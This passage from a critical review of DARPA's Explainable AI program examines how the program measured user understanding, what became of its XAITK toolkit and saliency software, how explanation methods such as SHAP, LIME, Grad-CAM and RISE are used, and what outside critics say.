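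These differences are more a lead for further research than a finding, because the researchers identified them from graphs, and with 17 predictions and two groups, some odd patterns would probably appear by chance. The effects also changed from move to move, so the results are more informative about when an explanation fails than about which people it fails. Knowing someone's style would not tell a designer which version to show them.

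Hamid and colleagues also found that women made significantly smaller errors than men with both versions, and concluded that the explanations worked less well for men. But everyone saw explanations, so the women may have been better at predicting this agent even without them.

### How much was already known

Researchers had been tailoring explanations to users for decades before the program. Mueller and colleagues report that in 1984 Wallis and Shortliffe adjusted a system's explanations to how users rated their own expertise and how much detail they wanted. In 1988, Moore and Swartout called for explanations "tailored to the needs of individual users". Mueller and colleagues also cite a 1990 study by Lamberti and Wallace as evidence that the effect of explanations depended on users' skill. In human-computer interaction, Kulesza and colleagues showed in 2013 that explanations influence people's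 mental models of software.

Researchers had built a system for part of the retrospective's medical example. Buchanan and colleagues (1995) described software that asked patients about their symptoms and summarised the answers for the doctor. The doctor or a nurse then entered the diagnosis and prescription, and the system used this record to answer the patient's questions and print information about migraine and its treatment tailored to that patient.

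DARPA's managers had access to much of this history. The psychology team produced the first version of its review in February 2018 and an expanded version a year later, well before the managers presented it as a conclusion of the program that there is no universal solution.

Their best reply is that the old idea still had to be tested, because lessons about explaining hand-written rules might not hold for neural networks. Hoffman and colleagues also found in their review that much of the recent writing on who needs which explanation was speculative, and their interviews replaced some of that speculation with data.

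The managers could add that the program had psychologists and machine learning researchers work on the same problem. This collaboration was needed, since Mueller and colleagues had to recommend that AI researchers report basic details of their studies, such as who took part, what instructions they received and what the control conditions were.

This defence is more convincing about collaboration than about evidence. The interviews appeared two years after the managers drew their conclusion, and they support only part of it. People's needs do vary, but job titles are a poor predictor of what someone needs. A lawyer and a contracting officer may want the same account of a system's biases, while two end users may disagree about whether they want an explanation at all.

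## Attempts to measure whether people understood

The program's managers wanted researchers to improve its unfinished measures by drawing more on psychology and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Understanding is hard to measure because researchers cannot observe it directly and have to infer it from what people say, predict and decide. These can support different conclusions about whether someone understood.

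### Four results that can diverge

In the psychology team's diagram, a successful explanation leads to satisfaction, then to an accurate mental model, and then to appropriate reliance on the system and good joint performance by the person and the system. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) treats these links as hypotheses and cites older experiments in which some of them did not hold. St-Cyr and Burns found that people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it. Berry and Broadbent found that people could run a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect idea of how it worked. Within the program, Charles River's explanations of pedestrian-detection software raised trust but did not improve predictions.

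People can also rely on software differently and still achieve the same joint performance with it. Suppose software checks 100 images for trucks and gets 80 right. An analyst who accepts every answer ends up with 80 correct. A second analyst rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers but also 10 of the 80 right ones, and so also ends up with 80, although only the second analyst catches any mistakes. If the software were right on only 50 images, and both analysts rejected right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the first would have 50 correct answers and the second about 69.

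### The measures Hoffman and colleagues proposed

The 2018 paper offers two tools for judging explanations. Researchers who did not build the system use the Goodness Checklist to judge the explanation itself, for qualities such as clarity and precision. Users fill in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale after working with the system, rating, among other things, whether the explanation has enough detail and lets them judge when to trust the software. These ratings are opinions, so a user can sincerely report knowing when to trust a system and still be wrong. Hoffman and colleagues warn that people often overestimate how well they understand complex systems.

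Early evidence for the satisfaction scale was limited. At a DARPA meeting of explainable AI researchers, 35 people judged whether each statement belonged in the scale. Only three called themselves psychologists, and the exercise did not involve the analysts or drone operators DARPA had in mind. The team counted "essential" and "useful" ratings together and got average agreement scores of 0.43 to 0.60 for different groups, where possible scores ran from −1 to 1. Some groups fell below the 0.50 benchmark the team cited.

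Eight students and junior researchers at the team's own institute then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of familiar technology, such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The gap is large, but with so few raters it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (the reported p-value was < 0.08). The test statistic in the paper, 0.455, would give a p-value of about 0.5. The decimal point is probably misplaced, since 4.55 would fit the reported p-value.

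Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but that conclusion is too strong. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details as well as errors, so the raters may have rated them low without noticing the errors. The test therefore doesn't show whether people would be satisfied with a fluent, detailed explanation that is wrong.

The paper lists eleven methods for assessing mental models and recommends using more than one. A prediction task is quick, but participants should also rate their confidence and explain their answers. Another method compares a user's account with an expert's. The paper's expert account of cruise control contains six basic claims, such as that the control unit calculates the car's speed. A user who mentions three of them has a half-complete model. This method needs an agreed expert account, which researchers may not have for a neural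 network.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest that teams could examine the mental models of just 10 to 12 participants. If better mental models correlated with better performance, later studies could measure performance alone. That would save a lot of work, but with 12 participants, only a correlation above roughly 0.58 would be statistically significant, so a team could easily miss a moderate one.

They also recommend measuring trust repeatedly during a study, because existing questionnaires treated it as fixed. A user might start out cautious, gain confidence from a good explanation and then lose all trust after a mistake that no human would make.

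One proposed measure of joint performance is the number of practice cases users need to reach a set standard. Hoffman and colleagues hoped this would put different systems on a "level playing field". It could do so only if the standards were equally hard to reach, which would have been easier to arrange if the program had not dropped its shared problems.

Even a sound measure does not establish what score is good enough. In the paper's example, a 90% success rate would be miraculous for a spinal surgeon, but a carpal tunnel specialist could be in trouble for anything lower. The paper concludes that "Metrics come from policy", meaning that someone has to choose the threshold. The retrospective does not set one, such as the share of an AI's errors that an analyst should catch before a system goes into use.

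### A scorecard for depth

The psychology team also developed a scale for rating how much explanatory information a system gives its users. Klein, Hoffman and Mueller presented an early version to DARPA in *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems* (2021). Hoffman and colleagues revised it in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023). The revised scale has seven levels above a null level for systems that offer no explanation.

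| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Features the AI looked at, for example in a saliency map |
| 2 | Examples of cases it got right |
| 3 | Examples of cases it got wrong |
| 4 | The rules or reasons behind its decisions |
| 5 | The reasons for its failures |
| 6 | Ways to explore what would change a decision |
| 7 | Two-way feedback that improves both the AI and the user's understanding |

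A system receives the highest level that any part of its explanation reaches. Early in DARPA's program, five of the eleven teams had explanations that were only at level 1. When the researchers later scored 34 systems from the wider literature, they placed nine at level 1, twelve at level 6 and two at level 7. (The paper's conclusion mentions only 11 reports at the top two levels, which does not match its own list.)

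The ratings require a good deal of judgment. Two of the paper's authors scored the systems independently and agreed on only about half. They reached full agreement after a third author joined and after several rounds of discussion and changes to the definitions. New raters might not agree as closely.

Two systems from DARPA's program show why levels can be hard to assign. The raters gave Oregon State's tank game level 3, apparently because they treated its reward bars as a set of cues. The bars show how the agent makes its choice, so level 4 would also be defensible. Berkeley's self-driving model, which takes advice from users, received level 4 rather than 7 because the advice changes how the car drives but not the explanations it gives.

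Hoffman and colleagues leave open whether explanations at higher levels give people better mental models. Results from the program suggest they may not always. BBN's written rules about its system's strengths and weaknesses offer more than a saliency map does, but they barely improved people's predictions. The scorecard can help a developer decide what to add to an interface, but explanations at a high level still need to be tested in an experiment.

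### Scoring the study instead of the explanation

Eric Vorm's team developed the explanation scoring system (ESS) for the program's final year. The ESS rates the design of a user study, not its results. It covers the task, domain, explanations, interface, users, hypothesis, data collection and analysis.

The name can be confusing, as can the retrospective's note crediting Vorm with the first comprehensive criteria for evaluating machine-generated explanations. The program's instruments differ in who does the rating and what they rate.

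| Instrument | Who rates | What they rate |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness Checklist | Independent researchers | The explanation in itself |
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | Users | Their own sense of understanding |
| Scorecard | Researchers or developers | The depth of what the system offers |
| ESS | Government evaluators | The design of a user study |

None of the four tests whether anyone has understood a system. The ESS comes closest to being useful for this, because a well-designed study is more likely to give a trustworthy answer.

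Readers cannot check how well it worked, because the retrospective includes neither the items nor the scores, and the evaluators do not seem to have published them elsewhere. The scores would have helped readers judge the program's evidence. They might show, for instance, whether the evaluators noticed the weaknesses in Berkeley's study of advice and trust.

### Giving credit for near misses

A prediction task looks like the most direct test of a mental model, but its scores are easy to misread. In Oregon State's tank game, the agent chose among four targets 14 times. Someone guessing at random would expect to get 14 × ¼ = 3.5 predictions right. The chance of getting seven or more right is:

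> P(7 or more) = sum, for k = 7 to 14, of C(14, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(14−k) ≈ 0.04

Here, C(14, k) is the number of ways to choose which k predictions are correct. One person with seven correct answers therefore probably did more than guess. But if 30 people all guessed, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would get seven or more right. Beating random guessing also doesn't show that the explanations helped, because people who know the rules of a game can predict sensible moves without them. The better comparison is with a group that played the same game but saw no explanations.

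Right-or-wrong scoring also gives no credit for near misses. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2025), Koujalgi, Anderson and other researchers at Penn State and Oregon State use the agent's own estimates to give partial credit, as Hamid and colleagues did when they measured the size of each prediction error. Loss in value, the same kind of measure, is the agent's value for its own choice minus its value for the predicted one. Loss in rank is how many places the predicted choice ranks below the agent's own.

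The agent's first decision in the tank game shows the difference.

| Target the person predicts | Points the agent expects | Right-or-wrong score | Loss in value | Loss in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's choice | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Its second preference | −28 | 0 | 59 | 1 |
| Its third preference | −284 | 0 | 315 | 2 |
| Its last preference | −313 | 0 | 344 | 3 |

Loss in value, unlike loss in rank, shows that the third preference was nearly as bad as the last. But ranks are easier to compare when an agent's values have no natural unit.

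Partial credit matters more when there are many options. Koujalgi and colleagues had 86 people predict four moves in an expanded version of tic-tac-toe with 36 squares. Only three people predicted the second move exactly. About 62% chose the same wrong square, but it was among the agent's four highest-rated moves. Ordinary scoring would suggest that almost nobody understood the agent, even though most people had a fairly good idea of which moves it rated highly.

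The paper's third measure compares the agent's ranking of moves with a ranking based on how many participants predicted each one. It adapts an existing formula that checks how many moves the tops of the two lists have in common. Under the original formula, a group that all correctly predicted the same square scored 0.57, while a group with some wrong predictions scored 0.65. The first group scored lower because its list had only one entry, so it couldn't match the agent's second and third preferences. Koujalgi and colleagues changed the formula to stop counting when the shorter list runs out, which raised the scores to 1.000 and 0.955.

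The new scoring, loss in rank, revealed little about the explanations. In the tic-tac-toe study, right-or-wrong scoring had shown no significant differences between the eight groups. Loss in rank showed one, for the first move (p = 0.042). The 13 people who had seen a combination of two displays predicted worse than people who had seen no explanation, averaging about 15 places below the agent's choice compared with about 11. This difference would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four moves. A reanalysis of the tank game found no significant differences.

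Koujalgi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether their methods are good enough. Of the 86 people, 80 predicted the agent's last move correctly because it could win immediately, and no scoring method can separate groups when nearly everyone knows the answer. A good player can also score well by choosing strong moves, without knowing anything particular about the agent. The most informative test cases are those where the agent does something a sensible person would not. The method also needs an agent that assigns a value to every option, so it will not work for a system that gives only a single answer.

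### Criteria that need no participants

User studies are slow, and according to *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), measures that rely on human subjects can also be very expensive and hard to reproduce. In *Position*, Dodge and Burnett (2020) argue that researchers can use satisfaction methods to assess one or a few explanations, but need better ways to judge an explanation's goodness to assess many.

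In the special issue, Chih-Kuan Yeh and Pradeep Ravikumar of Carnegie Mellon made the case for criteria that a computer can calculate. Their paper, *Objective criteria for explanations of machine learning models* (2021), covers three kinds of explanation: importance scores for features, sets of important features, and training examples that influenced a decision. For importance scores, their criterion is infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation predicts the model's response to changes in the input:

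> infidelity = average of (change the explanation predicts − change in the model's output)²

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a photograph shows a bicycle, and an explanation attributes 50 percentage points of that confidence to the wheels. If hiding the wheels lowers the confidence to 40%, the explanation was right and the error for that test is zero. If the confidence falls only 10 points, to 80%, the error is (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16. The computer repeats the test with many different changes to the photograph and averages the errors.

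Such a test is easy to run and repeat, and it can catch explanations that misdescribe the model, which a satisfaction survey would miss. Users may like a saliency map that highlights the wheels because wheels seem sensible to look at, even if the model was relying on the road. An explanation that misdescribes the model is unlikely to give people an accurate mental model of it.

A faithful explanation may still be impossible to understand. A full printout of a neural network's calculations would be perfectly faithful but almost useless to an intelligence analyst. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* similarly argues that a complete and correct explanation would probably help only developers and computer scientists, and that a mathematical proof of what a system can do is no substitute for testing it with people. In a slide presentation, Hoffman (2019) listed fidelity as one of several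 criteria for a good explanation. It makes sense to use automatic tests first to discard explanations that misrepresent the model, then test whether people can use the rest.

Objective criteria also involve choices. To test how important a bicycle's wheels are to a model, a researcher must decide whether to blur them, paint them grey or replace them with background, and the model may react differently to each. The benchmark in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) suggests how much the choice of measure can matter too. In one of its comparisons, occlusion, a method that hides parts of the input to see what changes, ranked second on one measure of faithfulness, sixteenth on another and fourteenth on infidelity. A developer could therefore make the same method look excellent or poor by choosing which test to report.

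### What has become standard

Researchers now have ready-made tools that hardly existed when the program began. The journal version of the 2018 paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), has at least 172 citations, although a paper can cite it without using the scales. Koujalgi and colleagues describe prediction tasks as widely used too, but note that most researchers still mark predictions simply as right or wrong.

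Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral (2023) write that there are still no universally accepted metrics or methods for evaluating explanations, and that user studies, the usual way to test explanations with people, are complicated to design. Many developers skip such studies, and only 11 of the 165 reports in the scorecard team's literature search discussed experiments with human participants.

Researchers have instead produced more questionnaires. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from Georgia Tech, proposes one that covers transparency, usability and how easily people can simulate the system in their heads. Its scores correlated with trust and performance. Hoffman and colleagues had not tested the link with performance when they first validated their satisfaction scale. The questionnaire could be a useful early check, but people who do well at a task may give the system better ratings.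 Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach have since developed a scale for how transparent a technology seems to its users. They point out that people want more transparency in some situations and less in others, so designers cannot assume that a higher score is always better.

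## Which techniques and software stayed in use

Outside critics have said that the XAI program left few durable, widely adopted techniques. DARPA can contribute to a technique by paying a team to invent it, by paying people to improve and package a method that someone else invented, or by funding research that influences later methods it didn't fund.

Invention, funding and influence require different evidence. Dates can rule out invention, since the program's teams started in May 2017 and did not invent methods published in 2016. Funding acknowledgments in papers show who paid for the work, but not that it would have stopped without the money. The best evidence of influence is later researchers using a method or writing that they built on it. Citation counts are less reliable, because researchers also cite papers to criticise them or to fill out a literature review.

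Durability also differs from adoption. A technique is durable if people still maintain or use it years later, and adopted if it has users outside the team that made it. Software with a paid maintainer can have few users, and widely used software can go without updates.

### What the toolkit collected

The managers predicted that the program's public Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) would interest anyone who uses AI in operational settings. Kitware, a software company in New York State, led its creation, according to Kitware's *Understanding AI with Saliency Maps* (2022). According to the retrospective's biographical notes, Turek had led a team at Kitware before he joined DARPA in 2018. This connection is a reason not to treat the managers' optimism about the toolkit as an outside opinion, though it is not evidence of favouritism.

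*XAITK* (2021), the toolkit's paper in the special issue, gives the toolkit two goals, which were to gather the program's results in a single public repository and to identify work with operational uses and help interested partners adopt it. The developers also built two software frameworks, one for analytics and one for autonomy, so that people could run algorithms from different teams in the same way. Without such frameworks, someone comparing three methods may have to get three unrelated programs working, because research code is often written for a single experiment.

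The XAITK repository covers much of the program's range. Its *Capabilities by Tag* includes Oregon State's After-Action Review for AI, Rutgers' Bayesian Teaching, the StarCraft counterfactuals, and datasets with explanations. An entry makes the work easier to find but does not show that anyone uses or maintains it.

One of these entries was developed further. Penn State's *Middleware for Interactive XAI with Tree-based AI Performance Evaluation* describes a project that extends both After-Action Review for AI and the search-tree displays. The researchers write that the project builds on their own earlier work for the program and the toolkit. The method has therefore lasted, but this is not evidence that outsiders adopted it.

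### The part that Kitware kept developing

Most of the later development visible in the toolkit's records concerns one package, xaitk-saliency, which produces saliency maps. Hu, Tunison and colleagues (2023), in *Xaitk-Saliency*, describe its design. All the methods it offered at that point were "black-box", meaning that they need only a model's inputs and outputs. The software works in two steps:

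1. It makes many altered copies of an image, for instance by sliding a grey square across it.
2. It runs the model on every copy and combines the outputs into a map of the areas that mattered.

Kitware separated the steps so that developers could reuse or recombine them. The approach works with almost any model, but it can take a lot of computing. The paper's sample code for explaining an object detector creates 500 masked copies of a single image, so the detector must run 500 times.

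The package had five methods in 2023.

| Task | Method | Paper that introduced it, as Hu and colleagues cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | Occlusion | 2014 |
| Classifying images | RISE | 2018 |
| Detecting objects | D-RISE | 2021 |
| Finding similar images | Similarity-based saliency maps | 2019 |
| Explaining trial-and-error learners | Perturbation-based saliency | 2018 |

The package covers a much narrower range than the program did. It has no reward bars, teaching examples or procedure for reviewing an agent's decisions. Hu and colleagues designed it mainly for data scientists, researchers and machine learning practitioners rather than the end users DARPA had in mind.

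### From DARPA to the Pentagon's testers

Kitware began looking for government users as the program ended. In 2021, it was discussing the package with the Joint AI Center, then the Defense Department's central AI office, which was considering explanations for its testing process. The package received an honourable mention in a hackathon for PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks.

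XAITK moved into military testing. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes its place in the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a program of the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office that develops software for testing AI models. After completing the first phase, Kitware received a one-year, $2.2 million award for the second. The award covers both XAITK and another Kitware toolkit, which tests how well vision models handle altered images. The XAITK documentation also acknowledges funding from the office.

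Kitware has adapted the software to its new purpose. According to the release notes for an XAITK adapter package, the package has a command that generates saliency maps for object detectors and datasets in MAITE, the common interface for JATIC's tools. Version 0.10.0 of the main package included a large overhaul of the code to support JATIC. The developers prioritize black-box methods because, according to the XAITK guide, testers may not have access to a model's internals. For example, a government tester checking a contractor's detector may only be able to submit images and see the outputs.

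A different office paid to continue the software after DARPA's program ended. This is the clearest case of the program's work passing to another part of government, and it at least partly met the toolkit's second goal. But Kitware is a paid contractor in JATIC, and in its undated account it still describes wider adoption across the department as a goal. The account does not establish how many testers use saliency maps, or whether a map has ever changed a decision to approve a system.

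Hu and colleagues give an example of why a tester might want a saliency map. Suppose two models detect aircraft equally well in the available images, but one relies on the aircraft's shadows. That model could fail on a cloudy day. A saliency map might reveal its reliance on shadows, which accuracy scores would not show.

Hu and colleagues compared two object detectors on aerial images and found that, for pedestrians, one relied more on the head and feet and the other on the torso. This does not tell a tester which model is safer, and they leave open whether the quality of a model's saliency maps indicates how well it will handle new conditions. They also describe the detectors' accuracy as similar, although the scores were 30.8 and 25.9, a relative difference of about 19%. A tester might choose the higher-scoring detector from those scores alone.

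In another example, surveillance software might confuse two people who look alike. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart, then covered parts of each image to map which details it used, such as shirt or shoe colour. Hu and colleagues suggest these maps can help people avoid false matches. The evaluation they describe used automatic scores and compared the maps with random ones, so it did not measure whether people made fewer mistakes.

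### How many people use it

The xaitk-saliency package has been durable. XAITK's *Release Notes* list 18 releases up to version 0.12.0. The *xaitk-saliency* page on DepScope, a website that tracks software packages, lists a later version, 0.14.2, and an update in February 2026. DepScope also reports very few downloads, 377 a week.

For comparison, the table includes four other explanation packages, *shap*, *lime*, *captum* and *grad-cam*. Their figures come from copies of their DepScope pages dated between 28 April and 31 May 2026.

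| Package | Weekly downloads | Last update |
|---|---|---|
| shap | 3,339,497 | March 2026 |
| lime | 110,140 | June 2020 |
| captum | 108,350 | March 2025 |
| grad-cam | 16,509 | April 2025 |
| xaitk-saliency | 377 | February 2026 |

Download counts don't show how many people use a package. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* says the counts are highly inaccurate. Copies saved on a person's computer lower them, scripts can inflate them, and unofficial copies of the package library can do either. These problems matter most for small packages. A single test server that reinstalls xaitk-saliency 50 times a day would account for 350 of the package's 377 weekly downloads, but hundreds of people on a military network could share one download.

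Even so, such errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The grad-cam package is the fairest comparison because it also produces maps for image models, and it has about 44 times as many downloads. SHAP has about 8,900 times as many, but it works on many kinds of data and so has a much larger potential audience.

Stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, work like bookmarks and provide another rough measure of popularity. RepositoryStats' *XAITK / xaitk-saliency* recorded 85 stars in March 2025. SHAP had 25,076 in May 2026, about 300 times as many, according to *shap*, a page on a separate download leaderboard. SHAP is more popular by both measures, but the ratios differ thirtyfold, so their exact values deserve little weight.

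A fault in the counting system made download totals from before 26 July 2018 too low by about a factor of ten. An apparent surge during the program's second year could reflect the repair, so the old totals also cannot show whether the program increased interest in these packages when it began.

### Four methods with many users

SHAP divides a model's prediction among the features that led to it. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit among players who worked together:

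> prediction = average prediction + sum of each feature's contribution

Suppose a model's average prediction for house prices is $200,000, and it predicts $300,000 for a particular house. Given only the local income level, it would predict $260,000, and given only the location, it would predict $230,000. Income therefore adds $60,000 if it is added first and $70,000 if it is added after location, so SHAP assigns it the average, $65,000. Location gets the remaining $35,000.

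With many features there are too many orders to try, so the software usually has to approximate. But it has a fast, exact method for models built from many decision trees, which may be one reason for its popularity. The leaderboard's figure of 12.3 million downloads in 30 days is roughly consistent with DepScope's weekly count.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a form of model induction that explains one prediction at a time. It fits a simpler model to the original model's outputs for many slightly changed versions of a single input. For a rejected loan application, the simpler model might show that small changes in income affect the output more than small changes in age. The explanation applies only to similar applications and could be wrong for very different ones.

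The CRAN page for *lime*, an R version of the method, cites a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues as its source, which confirms that the method preceded DARPA's program. The R version is a translation of the Python package, further evidence that the method spread between groups of programmers.

According to piwheels' *lime*, the LIME Python package has had no new release since June 2020, but it still has about 290 times as many downloads as the program's toolkit, xaitk-saliency. Some of these downloads may be indirect, since DepScope lists LIME among SHAP's dependencies and installing SHAP with certain optional parts could also download LIME. Most SHAP installations evidently do not include LIME, because its download count would otherwise be far higher.

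Grad-CAM makes saliency maps for neural networks that process images, and it needs access to the network's internals. A late layer of the network contains many small maps, each showing where a certain pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM measures how much a slight increase in each map would raise the score for a given answer, then combines the maps using those amounts as weights. The result shows roughly which areas of the image support the answer.

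Hu and colleagues call Grad-CAM "commonly used" and cite a 2017 paper for it. The program started in May 2017, so the year alone does not show whether the paper came before or after the start, and the research behind it may have begun earlier. The grad-cam package is a third-party collection of related methods, so its downloads do not measure use of the original method alone. The 2023 version of xaitk-saliency did not include Grad-CAM because the toolkit had only black-box methods, though Hu and colleagues mentioned Grad-CAM as a possible addition.

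Integrated gradients gives a score to each part of the input, such as a pixel. It starts from a neutral baseline, often a black image, and gradually changes it into the real one. A gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in one part of the input. The method averages the gradients along the way:

> score of a pixel = (actual value − baseline value) × average gradient for that pixel

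The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real image and its output for the baseline. A different baseline can therefore produce a different explanation. With a black baseline, for example, black pixels in the real image always score zero, even if the model needs them to recognise a black cat.

PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* lists integrated gradients among several methods in Captum, a package for PyTorch users, so Captum's weekly download count is weak evidence of how often people choose this method over the others. The SHAP package also has a tool that combines ideas from integrated gradients with its own approach. This influence is well documented, but download counts for integrated gradients would not measure it.

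### RISE

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) is a stronger candidate for a lasting contribution by the program, because its date fits and it has a place in the toolkit. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko for it. The method hides random parts of an image and records the model's confidence each time. In simplified form:

> importance of a pixel = model's average confidence across the copies in which that pixel is visible

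If a classifier averages 80% confidence that a photograph shows a bicycle when part of a wheel is visible, and 50% when a patch of road is visible, the wheel gets the higher score. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so outside testers can use it. Its drawbacks are that it needs many runs of the model and that the result varies slightly with the random masks.

RISE led to further methods, including D-RISE, which adapts it to object detectors, and MC-RISE, which Kitware later added to the toolkit. The 2018 paper also introduced two ways to score a saliency map. Deletion removes the pixels the map ranks highest and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. Insertion starts with those pixels missing and measures how quickly confidence rises as they return. Hu and colleagues report that the work on people who look alike used both scores.

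Kitware's use of RISE counts as adoption because people other than the method's inventors put it into working software. However, Kitware took part in the XAI program, so this is weaker evidence of wide appeal than use by an unconnected company would be. A method's inclusion in the toolkit also does not show who funded the original research, since the toolkit includes occlusion, which dates from 2014, before the program began.

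### Network dissection

Network dissection looks at what individual units inside a neural network respond to. Researchers show the network many images in which people have marked objects, materials or other concepts. They find the areas that activate a unit most strongly and compare them with the marked areas:

> overlap = area that is both active and marked ÷ area that is either active or marked

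If a unit's active areas overlap well with the marked lamps, the researchers label it a lamp detector. The label depends on which concepts people marked, so a unit that responds to round, bright objects could look like a lamp detector if the dataset has no concept that fits it better.

The managers list network dissection among the techniques their teams explored, for both ordinary networks and networks that generate images. They also describe a detector that learns from a single example and uses network dissection to find its most important features. The program therefore supported work with the method, but the original idea did not necessarily come from DARPA.

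Downloads would be a poor measure of network dissection's influence, because it is mainly a way for researchers to study a model, and someone can borrow the idea without installing the original code. Later researchers studying the insides of neural networks have asked similar questions, but that alone does not show that network dissection influenced them, because several groups could easily have wondered what a unit detects. A later paper that used the method or named it as a starting point would be convincing evidence.

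### Origins and present use compared

In the table, "unconfirmed" means that the package records and toolkit documents do not settle the point.

| Method | First paper | Funding from the program | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Date unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | About 3.3 million weekly downloads |
| LIME | 2016 | None for the invention, which came before the program | About 110,000 weekly downloads; no Python release since 2020 |
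| Grad-CAM | 2017, month unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | About 16,500 weekly downloads of one package, which includes related methods |
| Integrated gradients | Date unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Included in Captum, which has about 108,000 weekly downloads |
| RISE | 2018 | DARPA funded the toolkit that includes it; funding for the original paper unconfirmed | Included in xaitk-saliency, which has 377 weekly downloads |
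| Network dissection | Date unconfirmed | Program teams worked with it; funding for the original paper unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

This criticism applies most strongly to the program's own software. DARPA funded a toolkit to bring the program's results to a wider audience, but five years later the maintained package gets a tiny fraction of the downloads of other explanation packages. Its main institutional supporter is another office in the Department of Defense. That support may still prove valuable, because regular use by a few dozen military testers could matter more than the download count suggests.

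The evidence about individual methods is less conclusive. LIME was clearly not one of the program's inventions. SHAP, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients are widely used, but without confirmed funding, that is no reason to credit DARPA, though the program may still have had a part in them. RISE could have more users than xaitk-saliency, because people can run RISE from other code. These counts also leave out companies that build an explanation method into a commercial product, since neither the developers nor the customers would need to download the original package.

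## Judgments by outside critics

Published claims that DARPA's program left few durable, widely adopted techniques are hard to find. Most outside critics target explainable AI as a field and mention DARPA only briefly as background, if at all. The few who discuss the program mainly object to the kinds of explanation it funded or doubt that it helped the people it was meant for, and they say little about what became of its software.

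A criticism of the field applies to the program only if the program's teams did what the critic describes. For example, the complaint that researchers rarely test explanations on people fits much of the field but not a program built around user studies.

### Critics who name the program

The harshest verdict is in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by nearly 50 researchers from universities and companies. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write that "the legacy of the XAI program is increasingly questioned" and that critics think its challenges have outweighed its achievements. They say this shortly after describing DARPA's 2016 initiative, so readers will probably take it as a judgment on the program. But the works they cite make claims about the whole field, for instance that explainable AI is "in trouble", a myth or already "dead".

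The claim that explainable AI is dead seems to come from Tim Miller's 2023 paper "Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!" Miller wants AI systems to show people the evidence for and against each option they are considering, instead of recommending one answer and justifying it. He is proposing a different kind of explanation, which does not imply that DARPA's program achieved nothing.

Afroogh and colleagues also rely on the psychology team's scorecard study, which they say shows that most systems give shallow explanations. But some systems below the top two levels gave the rules or reasons behind their decisions, and such explanations are not obviously shallow. The systems also came from the wider literature, so their scores do not measure how well DARPA's teams did. Afroogh and colleagues write as if the study had shown that the highest level helps people most, but it left that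 question open.

Afroogh and colleagues complain that DARPA brought post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training, into the mainstream and made interpretable models "somewhat of an afterthought". As evidence, they write that the program funded LIME and Grad-CAM, but LIME predates the program and the program's role in Grad-CAM is unconfirmed.

Although DARPA suggested interpretable models and some teams planned to build them, the complaint about interpretable models is still partly right. In TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), program manager David Gunning called deep learning "sort of the only game in town", though he added that the program was also looking at other techniques. Interpretable models are also hard to find in the work that continued after the program, since the part of the toolkit that Kitware kept developing had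 only post-hoc methods in 2023.

In a widely cited 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who develops interpretable models, criticised DARPA's starting assumption that accuracy and explainability are in tension. She objected that the graph DARPA used to illustrate this had no measured axes, and she considered such a smooth tradeoff unusual when the data have meaningful features, such as a patient's age or test results. If a readable model is just as accurate, a hospital has no reason to accept an opaque one with an approximate explanation.

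However, much of the program dealt with images and video, where a single pixel means little and deep learning had a clear advantage. Rudin's argument is therefore stronger for medical records or loan applications than for the analyst's search software. The managers eventually moved somewhat closer to her position, reporting in the retrospective that explainability can improve performance.

Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020) criticised the program in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* while it was still running. They thought looking inside black-box models could be useful but was "not enough" to give people personalised and trustworthy explanations. They illustrated this with the different needs of a physician, a patient and a hospital administrator. The program's managers used a very similar example in the retrospective the following year, so they had come to agree with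 this criticism.

Chari and colleagues based their description of the program on a DARPA document from 2017, when the teams had barely started. They work in knowledge representation and recommend that systems record where each fact came from and how it was used. Such a record could show a physician which medical findings support a recommendation, but it would not explain why a neural network mistook a tractor for a truck, because the network does not reason from recorded facts.

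Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, who also have a rival approach, criticize the field in *Explaining Explaining*, a 2024 conference paper. They write that XAI researchers hedge the problem by redefining "explanation", and they cite Gunning's 2017 program update and the psychology team's review. They think researchers have settled for plausible rationales, which may have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

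This is a real risk for methods such as training a second network to describe the first in words, but it does not fairly describe Oregon State's reward bars, which show the agent's actual calculation. The update also contains little sign of a redefinition, since most people would expect an explanation to answer the user questions that DARPA listed in it.

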